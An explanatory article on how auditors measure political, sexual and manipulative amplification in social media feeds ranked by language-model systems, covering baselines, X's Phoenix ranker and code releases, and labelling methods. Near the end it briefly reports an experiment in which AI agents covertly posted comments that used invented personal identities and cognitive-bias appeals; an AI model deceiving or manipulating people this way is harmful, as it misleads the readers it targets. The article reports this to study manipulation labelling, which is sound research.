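# Auditing social media feeds ranked by language models for political, sexual and manipulative amplification

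## What does it mean for a feed to amplify something?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Early feeds were chronological, meaning that they showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Twitter's feed was chronological until 2016, when the company began using machine-learning models to pick and order posts, as other large platforms have done. The part of such a system that scores and orders posts for one user is the ranker, and a feed in the ranker's order is an algorithmic or ranked feed.

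Companies are now rebuilding rankers with the technology behind chatbots, and the term "LLM-driven ranker" covers several ways of doing so. A company can build the ranker on the transformer, the neural-network design that large language models (LLMs) use. It can give an ordinary ranker labels that a language model has written for each post. Or it can give a language model written instructions and have it choose the posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes X's 2026 system as predicting users' reactions with a transformer.

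Whoever sets the order of a feed influences who gets heard. Critics on the left and the right have accused platforms of biasing that order against them, and others worry about sexual or manipulative posts. An audit checks such suspicions against evidence. Companies have done a few audits themselves. Outsiders audit feeds by running fake accounts, collecting real users' feeds, or requesting data under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess their risks, undergo audits and give researchers data.

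A feed shows a user a few dozen posts out of millions, so it always gives some content more room than other content. Every audit therefore has to define "extra reach" by choosing a baseline to measure it against.

### How a feed is made

Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take too long, so the system builds a feed in stages. Fast methods first gather a candidate pool, the posts that the system will consider for this user at this moment. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) puts the pool's usual size at a few hundred posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, others from strangers. Filters remove posts that should not appear, such as duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts that break the platform's rules.

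The ranker then scores what remains. For each candidate, a model estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it or keep watching it. The umbrella word for these measurable actions is engagement. The estimates rest mostly on past behaviour: how people similar to this user reacted to posts similar to this one. The company sets a weight for each action, and the score is the weighted sum:

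score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an insult aimed at a politician has a 2% chance of each. If a like and a reply both count 1, the photo scores 0.05 and the insult 0.04, so the photo ranks first. If a reply counts 10 instead, the photo scores 0.14 and the insult 0.22, so the insult ranks first, though nothing about the user has changed. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

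After scoring posts, the system adjusts their order. A feed in strict score order could fill up with posts from one or two authors, so systems spread authors and topics out. Platforms also move down posts that a classifier has marked as probable hate speech or similar content. Position matters a great deal because people stop scrolling, so they mainly see the posts near the top. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds.

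### Amplification as a comparison

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, define amplification as a change in how widely posts travel under one algorithm compared with another, while users behave the same. The feed or pool on the other side of that comparison is the baseline. An auditor picks a kind of post, works out its rate (its share of all posts shown) in the ranked feed and in the baseline, and calculates one or both of these:

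amplification ratio = (rate in the ranked feed ÷ rate in the baseline) − 1

difference in percentage points = rate in the ranked feed − rate in the baseline

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared ranked and chronological feeds using data from April to August 2020 and the ranker that Twitter ran at the time. Its amplification ratio is 0% when content appears at the same rate in both feeds, 100% when the rate in the ranked feed is double, and negative when the ranked feed contains proportionally less of that content.

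The ratio and the difference can leave very different impressions. Suppose sexual posts make up 0.1% of the baseline and 0.3% of the ranked feed. The ratio of the increase to the baseline is 200%, but the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, or one extra post in every 500. If political posts go from 40% to 44%, the ratio is only 10%, but the user sees 20 extra political posts in every 500. The ratio is also undefined when the baseline rate is zero, which can happen with rare content. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on X in November 2024, as described in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They used the ratio for averages over many accounts, and the difference for one account on one day, when a chronological feed often contained no toxic posts.

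It also matters what the auditor counts. Huszár and colleagues counted reach, the number of people who saw at least one relevant post. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) show in *Auditing the audits* that reach can fall even as posts appear more often. They simulated a Twitter-like feed for 6,363 real accounts from France's political Twitter, using posts from March 2023 and a ranker they had trained on volunteers' likes and retweets. Among far-left users, ranking by predicted engagement lowered the number who saw any posts from MPs of the far-left party La France Insoumise by 9.7%, but raised the number of times those MPs' posts appeared by 34.4%.

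Posts have to be sorted into categories before anyone can calculate how much a feed amplifies each one. Listing politicians' accounts is easy, but a category like health misinformation is much harder to define. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* notes this difficulty in discussing attempts to write Twitter's definition of amplification into law.

### The choice of baseline

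In a hypothetical feed, right-leaning posts make up 20% of what a user sees, compared with 15% of the same user's chronological feed and 25% of the candidate pool. If the system ranked that pool only by predicted engagement, they would make up 22% of the feed.

| Baseline | Right-leaning share of the baseline | Amplification ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 15% | +33% | +5 points |
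| Candidate pool | 25% | −20% | −5 points |
| Engagement-only ranking | 22% | −9% | −2 points |

One newspaper could report that the feed boosts the political right by a third, and another that it cuts it by a fifth, without either making an arithmetic error.

Outside auditors often use the chronological feed for comparison, since platforms such as X offer it to every user. It shows what a person would see with the ranking turned off. But the two feeds differ in their pool of posts as well as their order, because the ranked feed adds posts from strangers. Morosini and colleagues say that their ratio measures the whole change from switching feeds and does not isolate the effect of ranking. In the invented example, strangers' posts could account for the entire increase. They might lean far enough right to raise the share from 15% to 25% before the ranking removes some of them.

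A chronological feed is also tilted towards people who post a lot. Exposure in such a feed is proportional to posting volume, as *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) assumes in its model, so an account that posts forty times a day gets ten times the space of one that posts four times.

A chronological baseline can also hide a bias that has lasted for years. People find accounts to follow partly through the platform's own recommendations, so past bias affects which accounts they follow. Lum and Lazovich built a toy model of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). They simulated 100 accounts with identical interests, gave some of them an undeserved boost in the ranking, and let every account follow a random few of those that came up in its feed. After 50 rounds they compared the ranked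 feed with the chronological one. The boost was still running at the same strength, but they measured no amplification, because the favoured accounts had gathered so many followers that they filled the chronological feed too. If the first 50 rounds had been fair, the same comparison would have found the ranked feed giving those accounts about four times as many views as the chronological feed, at the largest boosts. Real people do not follow accounts at random, as the two researchers concede, but it is clear that this kind of past bias makes the comparison understate amplification.

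Using the candidate pool as the baseline isolates the effects of everything that happens after posts enter the pool, namely the scoring, ordering and corrections. A feed of random draws from the pool would, on average, give the same baseline. This baseline cannot reveal a lean in the pool itself, and outsiders rarely get to see the pool.

Using engagement-only ranking as the baseline isolates the effect of whatever the company has added to engagement prediction, such as demotions, diversity rules or a boost for particular accounts. This suits an auditor who suspects the company of favoring some content. It is a poor choice for anyone who thinks engagement ranking is itself the problem, because any amplification that engagement ranking causes counts as zero.

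Comparing a ranker with its earlier version isolates the effect of an update. The earlier version is therefore the baseline for judging a switch to any of the three kinds of LLM-driven ranker. The comparison works best where the company keeps a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old version. If the old ranker also gave right-leaning posts 20%, the ratio would be 0%, and the comparison would miss any bias the two versions share. The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Stray and colleagues report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a change, and publishers also adjust what they post.

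They consider no baseline neutral and recommend using more than one. In the invented feed, the right-leaning share rises from 15% in the chronological feed to 25% in the pool, then falls to 22% after ranking by predicted engagement and to 20% after the company's extra rules are applied. An auditor with all four figures would know where in the system to look, which would not be clear from any single ratio.

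Lum and Lazovich suggest that for overtly harmful posts, auditors should simply count how many people see them instead of comparing the feed with a baseline. Pornography in a 13-year-old's feed is a problem even if a chronological feed would have contained just as much.

### Exposure, cause and intent

"The feed favours the right" can mean that the feed shows more right-leaning posts than some baseline, that the ranker causes the difference, or that the company wanted it. People easily treat one claim as if it established the next, but each needs different evidence.

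Counting posts is enough to establish exposure, given a baseline and a workable definition of right-leaning. Cause is harder to establish because users and rankers influence each other. Someone who lingers on right-leaning posts gets more of them and follows a few of the people who write them, and those writers notice which posts spread and write more like them. Stray and colleagues suggest ways to interrupt this feedback loop, including randomly assigning users to different rankers and running test accounts that follow a fixed script. Even with random assignment, one group's ranker can affect what another group sees. In Twitter's experiment, people with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had shared from ranked feeds, which is why Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the true effect.

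Auditors can almost never infer intent from a feed's output. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) subtracted the number of posts each account had in users' chronological timelines from the number it had in their ranked timelines, under Twitter's 2023 ranker. The difference was far larger for Elon Musk, the company's owner, than for anyone else. A rule written for Musk would produce that result, and so would an engagement model that had learned how strongly people react to him. Distinguishing between these explanations requires code, internal messages or testimony. Twitter made a similar point about its own study in 2021, saying that it had identified what was happening but that explaining why was much harder.

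A political skew can arise without anyone planning it. The ranker in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation only predicted likes and retweets. It drew on the same posts from followed accounts as the chronological feed, so the difference came from the ordering alone. Across all users, posts by far-right MPs appeared 69.6% more often under engagement ranking. When the researchers split users by their politics, people mostly seemed to be getting more posts from their own side. Far-left users saw 42.2% more posts from Communist MPs and 30.8% fewer from the centrist party LREM. They also saw more of some far-right MPs, who shared their hostility to elites. The simulation used a simple model, not Twitter's own ranker, but it shows that a gain for the right doesn't prove that somebody chose it.

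How a ranker combines predicted reactions into a score can matter too. Li and Gao studied posts on X about the 2024 US election, using a reconstruction of the ranker that X published in 2023. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility ones. A weighted sum lets many quick likes and reposts make up for the missing replies. In their simulations, changing the weights did little to close the resulting gap in exposure, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better.

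In 2018 Facebook changed how it scored posts, with the stated goal of showing fewer posts from media and brands and more from friends and family. The new formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change backfired as well, because divisive posts reliably get comments, though public documents are not enough to confirm it.

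Auditors have reason to care about such accidents because a skewed feed affects its readers the same way whatever the motive, and the DSA requires platforms to assess risks whether or not they are deliberate. Platforms can also change the goals they set for their feeds. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, notes that platforms which aim for viewing time tend to recommend calmer material than those which aim for comments and shares, because people end intense sessions sooner. A side effect is also not entirely unintended once a company has learned of it and left it in place.

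### Levels of access

An auditor's level of access determines which of these claims they can support. The levels are roughly as follows, though an audit may combine several.

1. Watching the screen: the auditor records what the feed shows to volunteers or test accounts. This gives rates for the ranked feed and often the chronological one, but not for the pool.
2. Black-box access: the auditor also chooses the inputs, for instance an account's stated age or the posts it likes, and observes what comes out.
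3. Platform records: the company hands over data on which posts reached which users, ideally with the candidates that lost out.
4. Experiments: the company assigns users at random to different feeds and shares the results, or lets the auditor design the test.
5. Outside-the-box access: the auditor gets contextual information about the system, such as design documents and the results of internal tests.
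6. White-box access: the auditor inspects the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the source code and the training procedure.

Researchers disagree about how deep an audit must go. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for white-box and outside-the-box access when the stakes call for close scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum, because it yields evidence about the actual system and requires no knowledge of its inner workings. These positions are compatible, since a thorough audit can need more than the minimum access.

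An auditor with black-box access can learn less about a feed than about a chatbot, however. The auditor can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times with one word changed, but nobody outside the company can replay an X account's history with a different age. As Morosini and colleagues explain, the auditor has to run another account and observe what happens to it. Even white-box access typically leaves out the training data. A ranker's weights also don't include a record of the posts it scored, so an auditor who had only the weights could work out how the ranker treats two given posts but not how often anyone saw either.

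## What does a language model do when it ranks a feed?

An auditor who inspects an LLM-driven ranker may find an instruction written in English, or only a neural network that has never processed a sentence. This section divides the three kinds of ranker described earlier into four designs, because a transformer can either score posts that another part of the system supplies or generate the identifiers of posts itself.

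### Four designs

A transformer takes in a sequence and calculates, for each item, how much to draw on each of the others. This step is called attention. In a chatbot, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts the next one. The sequence can also be a list of things somebody has done in an app.

A transformer trained on engagement histories takes in a user's recent likes, replies and reposts together with a candidate post, and outputs the probability that the user will like the post, reply to it and so on. Engineers adjust its internal numbers until the forecasts match what users did. The company makes value judgements when it chooses whose behaviour to train on, which reactions to forecast and how much each forecast should count. For example, if the company has the model forecast replies but never asks users whether they regretted the time they spent, the ranking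 doesn't account for regret.

A company can instead keep its existing ranker and have a language model label or embed the posts. A label puts a post in a category, such as spam or adult content. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a post, and posts on similar subjects get similar lists. With labels, the company makes judgements when it defines the category, words the prompt, sets the confidence needed to apply the label, and decides what happens to labelled posts. Embeddings are harder to inspect. If posts about two parties have very different embeddings, the ranker can learn to treat them differently even though nobody labelled the posts by party.

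In generative retrieval, engineers give every item a short code such as 12-407-88, and similar items share their opening numbers. A transformer takes in the codes of what a user has watched and produces the code of the next item one token at a time, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind that both retrieves and ranks videos at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The researchers trained it further with a reward model, a second network that estimates how much a user would like a given list of videos. YouTube's version starts from Gemini, Google's language model. *PLUM* (Ruining He and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained Gemini further on video descriptions and viewing histories, then taught it to output the codes of videos to recommend.

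The company shapes both systems by deciding which past choices to treat as good examples, and it also shapes OneRec through the reward. PLUM replaces only the retrieval step, so a candidate pool still exists, but OneRec has no separate pool that an auditor could use as the baseline, even with full access.

A company can also prompt a language model to choose posts from a list. The prompt might contain fifty posts, a description of the user and the instruction "pick the ten that this person would find most informative". The instruction expresses a value judgement in plain words that anyone who obtains it can read, and some products let users write it themselves. Much of the judgement still happens inside the model, because the instruction doesn't define "informative". Researchers can test the model for bias by giving it altered posts.

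X combines these designs. It has also published far more of its code than its rivals, so its For You feed, which users see by default, is a good worked example.

### How X fills the candidate pool

X keeps recent posts from followed accounts in a store called Thunder. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow come mainly from a search run by Phoenix, which is also the name of the ranking model. X's notes to the May 2026 code, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describe the search as a "two-tower" model. One network turns the user's features and engagement history into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and another turns each post into one. The system then multiplies the user's list by each post's list position by position, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

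In a simplified, invented example with two numbers per list, a user is represented by (0.8, 0.1), one post by (0.9, 0.2) and another by (0.1, 0.9). The first post scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the second scores 0.17, so only the first is likely to enter the pool. If the first number tracked an interest in right-wing politics, this user's pool would lean right before the ranker scored any posts, and an audit that used the pool as its baseline would miss that lean.

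The August 2026 code adds a second way of finding strangers' posts, SimClusters, which is carried over from Twitter's older system. For each request, this version of the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them, selects 50 and shows 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code. The extra 15 can replace posts that later safety checks remove.

### What the Phoenix transformer predicts

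The ranking model receives the user, the user's history and the candidate posts as input. According to X's January documentation, *Phoenix* (2026), each item in the history combines a post, its author, what the user did with it and where in the app this happened. A candidate has the same parts except for the action. To represent these parts, the model uses a hash, a fixed calculation that turns an identifier into a position in a table, and looks up the numbers stored there.

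The post's wording is not among those inputs. A ranker built this way can use patterns in who reacts to whom to predict that someone will reply to an insult, without processing the insult itself. X calls the model "Grok-based" because its engineers adapted the transformer code of Grok-1, an earlier version of the company's chatbot, and gave it new inputs and outputs. The term need not mean that a chatbot judges each post.

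X's 2023 ranker already used forecasts. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes it as a weighted sum of predicted probabilities. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz instead describes the 2023 ranker as counting actual likes and shares, and contrasts it with a new one that relies on how likely "Grok thinks" a user is to react. The bigger change was in how X makes the forecasts. According to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter on the May code, the old system relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, meaning inputs that engineers had designed one by one. X says it has eliminated all of these and that the transformer now finds patterns in the user's history without them.

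Phoenix scores many candidate posts in one pass, but it scores each one using only the user, the user's history and the post itself, not the other candidates. X calls this candidate isolation. A post's scores therefore don't depend on which other posts are in the batch, so X can store and reuse them.

Changing one post doesn't affect the model's forecasts for the others, which helps an auditor who has the model. For the same reason, the transformer cannot take into account that a feed already contains twenty political posts, so a later step has to impose any limit on repetition. Stored scores can mislead an auditor who records feeds from outside. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes and can build a refreshed feed from them, so ten refreshes within three minutes may amount to little more than one observation.

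### From forecasts to an order

X's formula is the weighted sum introduced earlier, but some of its weights are negative. The May documentation lists 15 predicted actions. Eleven, such as liking, replying and following the author, raise the score. The other four lower it: tapping "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including how many seconds a user will spend on the post. X kept the weights secret until August. Antipov (2026) gives the main ones in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on that release.

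| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Two invented posts show how much one of these numbers can matter. A certain user has a 10% chance of liking a recipe, a 0.4% chance of replying to it and no chance of reporting it. The same user has a 6% chance of liking a post that insults a politician, a 1.4% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it.

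| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score | Score if a report counted −468 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Insult | 0.030 | 0.070 | −0.023 | 0.077 | 0.053 |

With X's weights, the insult ranks first. Doubling the penalty for a report puts the recipe first, even though the forecasts stay the same and the chance of a report is only one in ten thousand.

Each weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. After the August release, many people divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. X also says that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those averages, the report term subtracts less than half of what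 the like term adds.

X's engineers also change the sum in particular cases. When the user and the author of an original post follow each other, a bonus can raise the weight of a reply from 5 to 20. If the insult in the example came from such a mutual follower, its score would rise from 0.077 to 0.287. The bonus would favour political posts wherever mutual followers argue about politics, even though it isn't based on a post's topic.

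The system then adjusts the ranking. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from followed accounts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. One little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can rise to around fifteenth place. Another step separates similar posts. Finally, the system may rearrange ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside content it considers safe for brands. This last step could move a political or sexual post for reasons unrelated to the user, so the order an auditor records on screen is not quite the ranker's order.

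A trained network makes the forecasts, but people chose the weights, the discounts and the bonus, even though X says it removed every hand-engineered feature and "most heuristics". Anyone can now read and dispute those choices, but examining what the network learned is much harder.

X's earlier code openly singled out Musk's posts and measured Republicans and Democrats separately. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an expert comment from a German media research institute in January 2026, argues that a preference for right-wing extremist content is now built into the trained model, because such content draws a disproportionate share of reactions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation makes this plausible, since a ranker that only predicted likes and retweets gave far-right politicians more space. Neither the simulation nor X's code establishes that Phoenix ranks such content higher.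 Phoenix predicts each user's reactions, so it should predict few reactions to right-wing posts from a user who ignores them.

### Where Grok does process posts

In October 2025 Musk wrote on X that Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, and match users with what they would find interesting. The published code supports part of that. X's Grox service, first released in May 2026, sorts posts into categories, detects spam, checks posts against the platform's rules and produces embeddings. *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (2026) explains that Grox uses Grok's vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. This model processes the content of posts to produce labels and embeddings, while Phoenix makes the forecasts that determine a post's rank for each user.

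Saving computation is one likely reason for this division. Suppose 100 million people each refresh their feed ten times a day, and each refresh involves 1,000 candidate posts. A chatbot that judged every candidate for every user would make a trillion judgements a day. Labelling each of 100 million new posts once would take 100 million judgements, or one ten-thousandth as many.

Labels can matter as much as scores, because X has a separate set of rules that allow each post, put it behind a warning or drop it. Antipov lists labels for sexual content, violent images, hateful speech, spam, impersonation and breaches of "civic integrity", among others. Some sexual posts stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from strangers' recommendations. The rules are generally looser for followers, and according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 checks. Some spam labels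 come from classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which makes mistakes more common. X accepts those mistakes more readily when the viewer doesn't follow the author.

Labels and filters also matter for political audits. One civic-integrity label can confine a post to its author's own page. A filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections removes certain posts from recommendations, but treats posts from accounts the viewer follows differently. If a language model wrongly applied a restrictive label more often to one party's posts, that party would lose reach among people who don't follow it, while its followers would notice little. Phoenix's forecasts would not explain the loss.

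Outsiders can't check for this from the code. The anonymous guide *What's missing* reports that X has withheld the prompts Grox uses and replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. An auditor can see that a category exists, but not the instruction that defines it or, where the cutoff is hidden, how severe a post must be before a rule applies.

### What X has released and what it has kept

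The word "weights" has two meanings here, and news reports can easily confuse them. The score weights are the few dozen numbers by which X multiplies the forecasts, while the model's weights are the numbers Phoenix learned in training. X has published the score weights, but not the weights of the Phoenix model that runs the live feed.

| Release | What X added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
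| 20 January 2026 | Example code for retrieval and ranking, and code for assembling the feed | Score weights, any trained model, training data |
| 15 May 2026 | A small trained Phoenix model, Grox, code for placing ads | Score weights, the production model, training data |
| 13 August 2026 | Score weights, visibility rules, spam scoring, Phoenix's training and serving code, synthetic data | The production model, real training data, Grox's prompts, some cutoffs |

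Musk had promised more on 10 January. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that he pledged to publish, within seven days, all the code that recommends posts and ads, and to repeat this every month with notes on what had changed.

An auditor can run the small model from May to learn how the parts fit together. It has two transformer layers, while Grok-1 has 64. The auditor could also give it two posts and compare the forecasts, but the result would describe only the small model, since the production version may have learned something else from other data.

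Just after the January release, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was "redacted" and gave a false impression that outsiders could use it to audit the system. X had published the score weights in 2023 but left them out this time, citing security. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever engineers build around it. Lazzaroni, who simulates social platforms for research, pointed out that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

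The August release dealt with the complaint about score weights. It only partly dealt with Lazzaroni's complaint, because researchers can now train their own version of Phoenix but still can't run X's. Foroughifar's complaint still stands. Thickstun also pointed out that more of the decisions now happen inside networks that even the company's own engineers don't fully understand, a problem that releasing code can't solve. Publishing the production model would let outsiders measure its behaviour, but that behaviour would still be hard to explain.

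X says it published the code because users should be able to find out for themselves whether the platform limits their reach and whether the system is fair (statement quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Alongside the August code, X began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a monthly summary of the labels X has applied to their account and posts. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker outside the company and that X would consider improvements to the code from the public (reported in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*).

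Publishing the code lets researchers look for the effects of the 0.75 discount and the reply bonus, which no outsider could have known about from watching a feed. A published rule also commits the company in a way that a press statement does not, because former employees and regulators can compare it with the rule actually in use. Coleman's claim about running the ranker needs qualifying, however, because anyone who runs the code without the production model gets a different model's forecasts.

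The code alone also cannot show how much the feed amplifies anything. Two copies of Phoenix with identical code and score weights, but trained on different histories, could show a party's posts to quite different numbers of people. An auditor can use the code to decide what to look for, but has to measure exposure some other way.

The public code also may not match what X's servers run. In July 2026 Musk promised that independent auditors would check whether it does. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted on 25 July that X had named no auditor and described no procedure. Even an accurate copy goes out of date when X changes its system. SpaceXAI, the Musk company that hosts the code, updated it on 10 September. On 20 October Musk announced two more changes to the recommendations, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes as a move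 away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. A study that uses the August score weights to explain a feed collected in November would need to show that they still applied.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

X's main rivals have published papers about their models but not a comparable body of ranking code. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) at Meta treated recommendation as predicting the next item in a sequence of user actions, and reported using models of up to 1.5 trillion parameters (learned numbers) in live products. This makes Meta's work the closest to Phoenix of the designs above. In *RankMixer*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe a billion-parameter ranker at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. They tested it on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and replaced the transformer's attention step with a way of mixing information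 that takes less computation. In YouTube's PLUM, a language model chooses candidates and other models decide the final order.

These papers report which designs worked and how much they raised engagement, but not the current score weights, demotion rules or share of traffic each model handles. An auditor of Instagram or TikTok therefore starts with less information than an auditor of X, and often can't be confident which of the four designs produced a given feed.

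## How do auditors decide that a post is political, sexual or manipulative?

Few auditors can categorize every recorded post by hand, whatever kind of ranker the feed uses. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) had to label about 394,000 videos that their test accounts watched between April and November 2024. Auditors of large feeds usually write a definition, check that people can apply it consistently, and then use software to apply it to every post. A mistake at any of these steps can change the amplification figure.

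### Political posts

Morosini and colleagues published the exact definitions they applied to X's feeds from November 2024. Those feeds predate the release of Phoenix by more than a year. A tweet is political if it clearly refers to the US presidential election, to US political institutions or policy, to candidates, officials or parties, or to a partisan position. Doubtful tweets count as not political. A political tweet counts as left-leaning or right-leaning only if it clearly takes a liberal or conservative position, and otherwise it is neutral.

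These rules separate topic from stance. "Polls in Ohio close at 7:30" is political but neutral, and so is "I cried all night over the result", since either side might have written it. Naming a politician isn't enough to make a tweet partisan, and sarcasm counts only when the stance is unmistakable. The definition of "political" excludes tweets about a German election, so an auditor in Europe would have to change it before using it.

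In the chronological feeds, 38.0% of tweets were political. Neutral political tweets were the largest group, at 16.6% of all tweets, followed by right-leaning tweets at 14.9% and left-leaning tweets at 6.5%. If the labelling model labels one side's opinions as neutral more often than the other's, the measured balance will shift even though the feed hasn't changed.

Other studies label authors instead of posts. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) prompted December 2025 and January 2026 versions of language models from three companies to choose ten posts out of 100. To check whether the choices favoured one political side, they had two smaller models infer each Twitter author's politics from a profile and up to 20 posts, adding more posts if the models disagreed. Authors on whom the models never agreed stayed "unknown", and they wrote 36.6% of the posts in the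 pool. Labelling by author also counts a conservative's nonpolitical posts, such as a cake recipe, as right-leaning exposure, which labelling each post would avoid.

### Sexual posts

Whether a borderline post counts as sexual depends on the purpose of the audit. A video showing how to check for breast cancer contains nudity but is health information. A caption full of innuendo may contain no explicit words, and a fully clothed selfie may advertise a paid adult account. Someone worried about a 13-year-old's feed may want to include suggestive posts, while someone checking whether a platform enforces its own rules needs only the posts that break them.

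Pinterest takes the second approach. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a given policy, as the policy stands that day. When experts review posts that the company's language model has wrongly flagged, they typically find borderline material rather than plainly harmless posts. A small change in where the policy draws the line could change the count a great deal, and a platform could lower its measured rate by loosening its rules. An outside auditor can avoid this problem by labelling explicit, suggestive and educational posts separately, so that readers can choose which categories to count as sexual.

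The labeller also needs to process a post's images. Morosini and colleagues classified only the text of tweets, which would miss a sexual photo with a bland caption. Pinterest's model receives pictures and video frames as well as text. Keywords can also mislabel a post attacking gay people as sexual content because it mentions sexuality. Morosini and colleagues put such posts under polarisation.

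### Manipulative posts

Calling a post manipulative usually implies something about its author's honesty or intentions, but a coder (a person who assigns labels) often has only the post as evidence. The invented examples below show what other information a coder may need.

| Kind of post | Example | What the coder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | "Class sizes have doubled. Vote yes on the school levy." | The text |
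| Deception | "I'm a nurse here and I saw them burn ballots", written by someone who is not a nurse | The facts, and who the author is |
| Engagement bait | "Like if you love your mum, scroll past if you don't" | The text |
| Outrage bait | A made-up story about police closing a child's lemonade stand, posted to collect angry replies | The facts, and the author's other posts |
| Hostility to the other party | "Every one of them hates this country" | Whom "them" refers to |

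Researchers tend to replace these broad categories with narrower features that coders can find in the text. Morosini and colleagues call a tweet polarising if it distinguishes between social groups and sets them in moral conflict, for example by blaming one group or calling it a threat. "Democrats want higher taxes than Republicans" meets only the first condition. An attack on one politician counts only if it extends to a group. The team measured toxicity separately with Detoxify, a ready-made classifier that scores each tweet from 0 to 1, and counted tweets scoring above 0.5 as toxic.

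Neither measure is the same as manipulation, because people can be sincere when they write polarising posts and polite when they try to deceive. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) comes closer by labelling the techniques in comments that AI agents posted covertly during a field experiment that was later discontinued. It records where the agents used a personal identity or appealed to a cognitive bias, such as people's preference for evidence that confirms their beliefs. Honest writers use some of these techniques too, so auditors who report "manipulative" posts should specify which of these they counted.

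### From a definition to a label

The written definition, with its rules for hard cases, is called a codebook. Two or more coders apply it independently to the same posts, and the researchers check how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading for rare categories. If 2% of posts are sexual and two coders each flag 2% at random, they will still agree on about 96% of posts. Researchers therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

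kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 97% raw agreement, the two coders in this example would have a kappa of only about 0.23.

The two human raters in *How Far Did They Go?* agreed on cognitive biases with a kappa of 0.835. However, they were correcting labels a language model had already given the comments, which may have influenced both raters in the same way. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of multilingual labelling, avoids this by showing coders the model's answer only after they have given their own.

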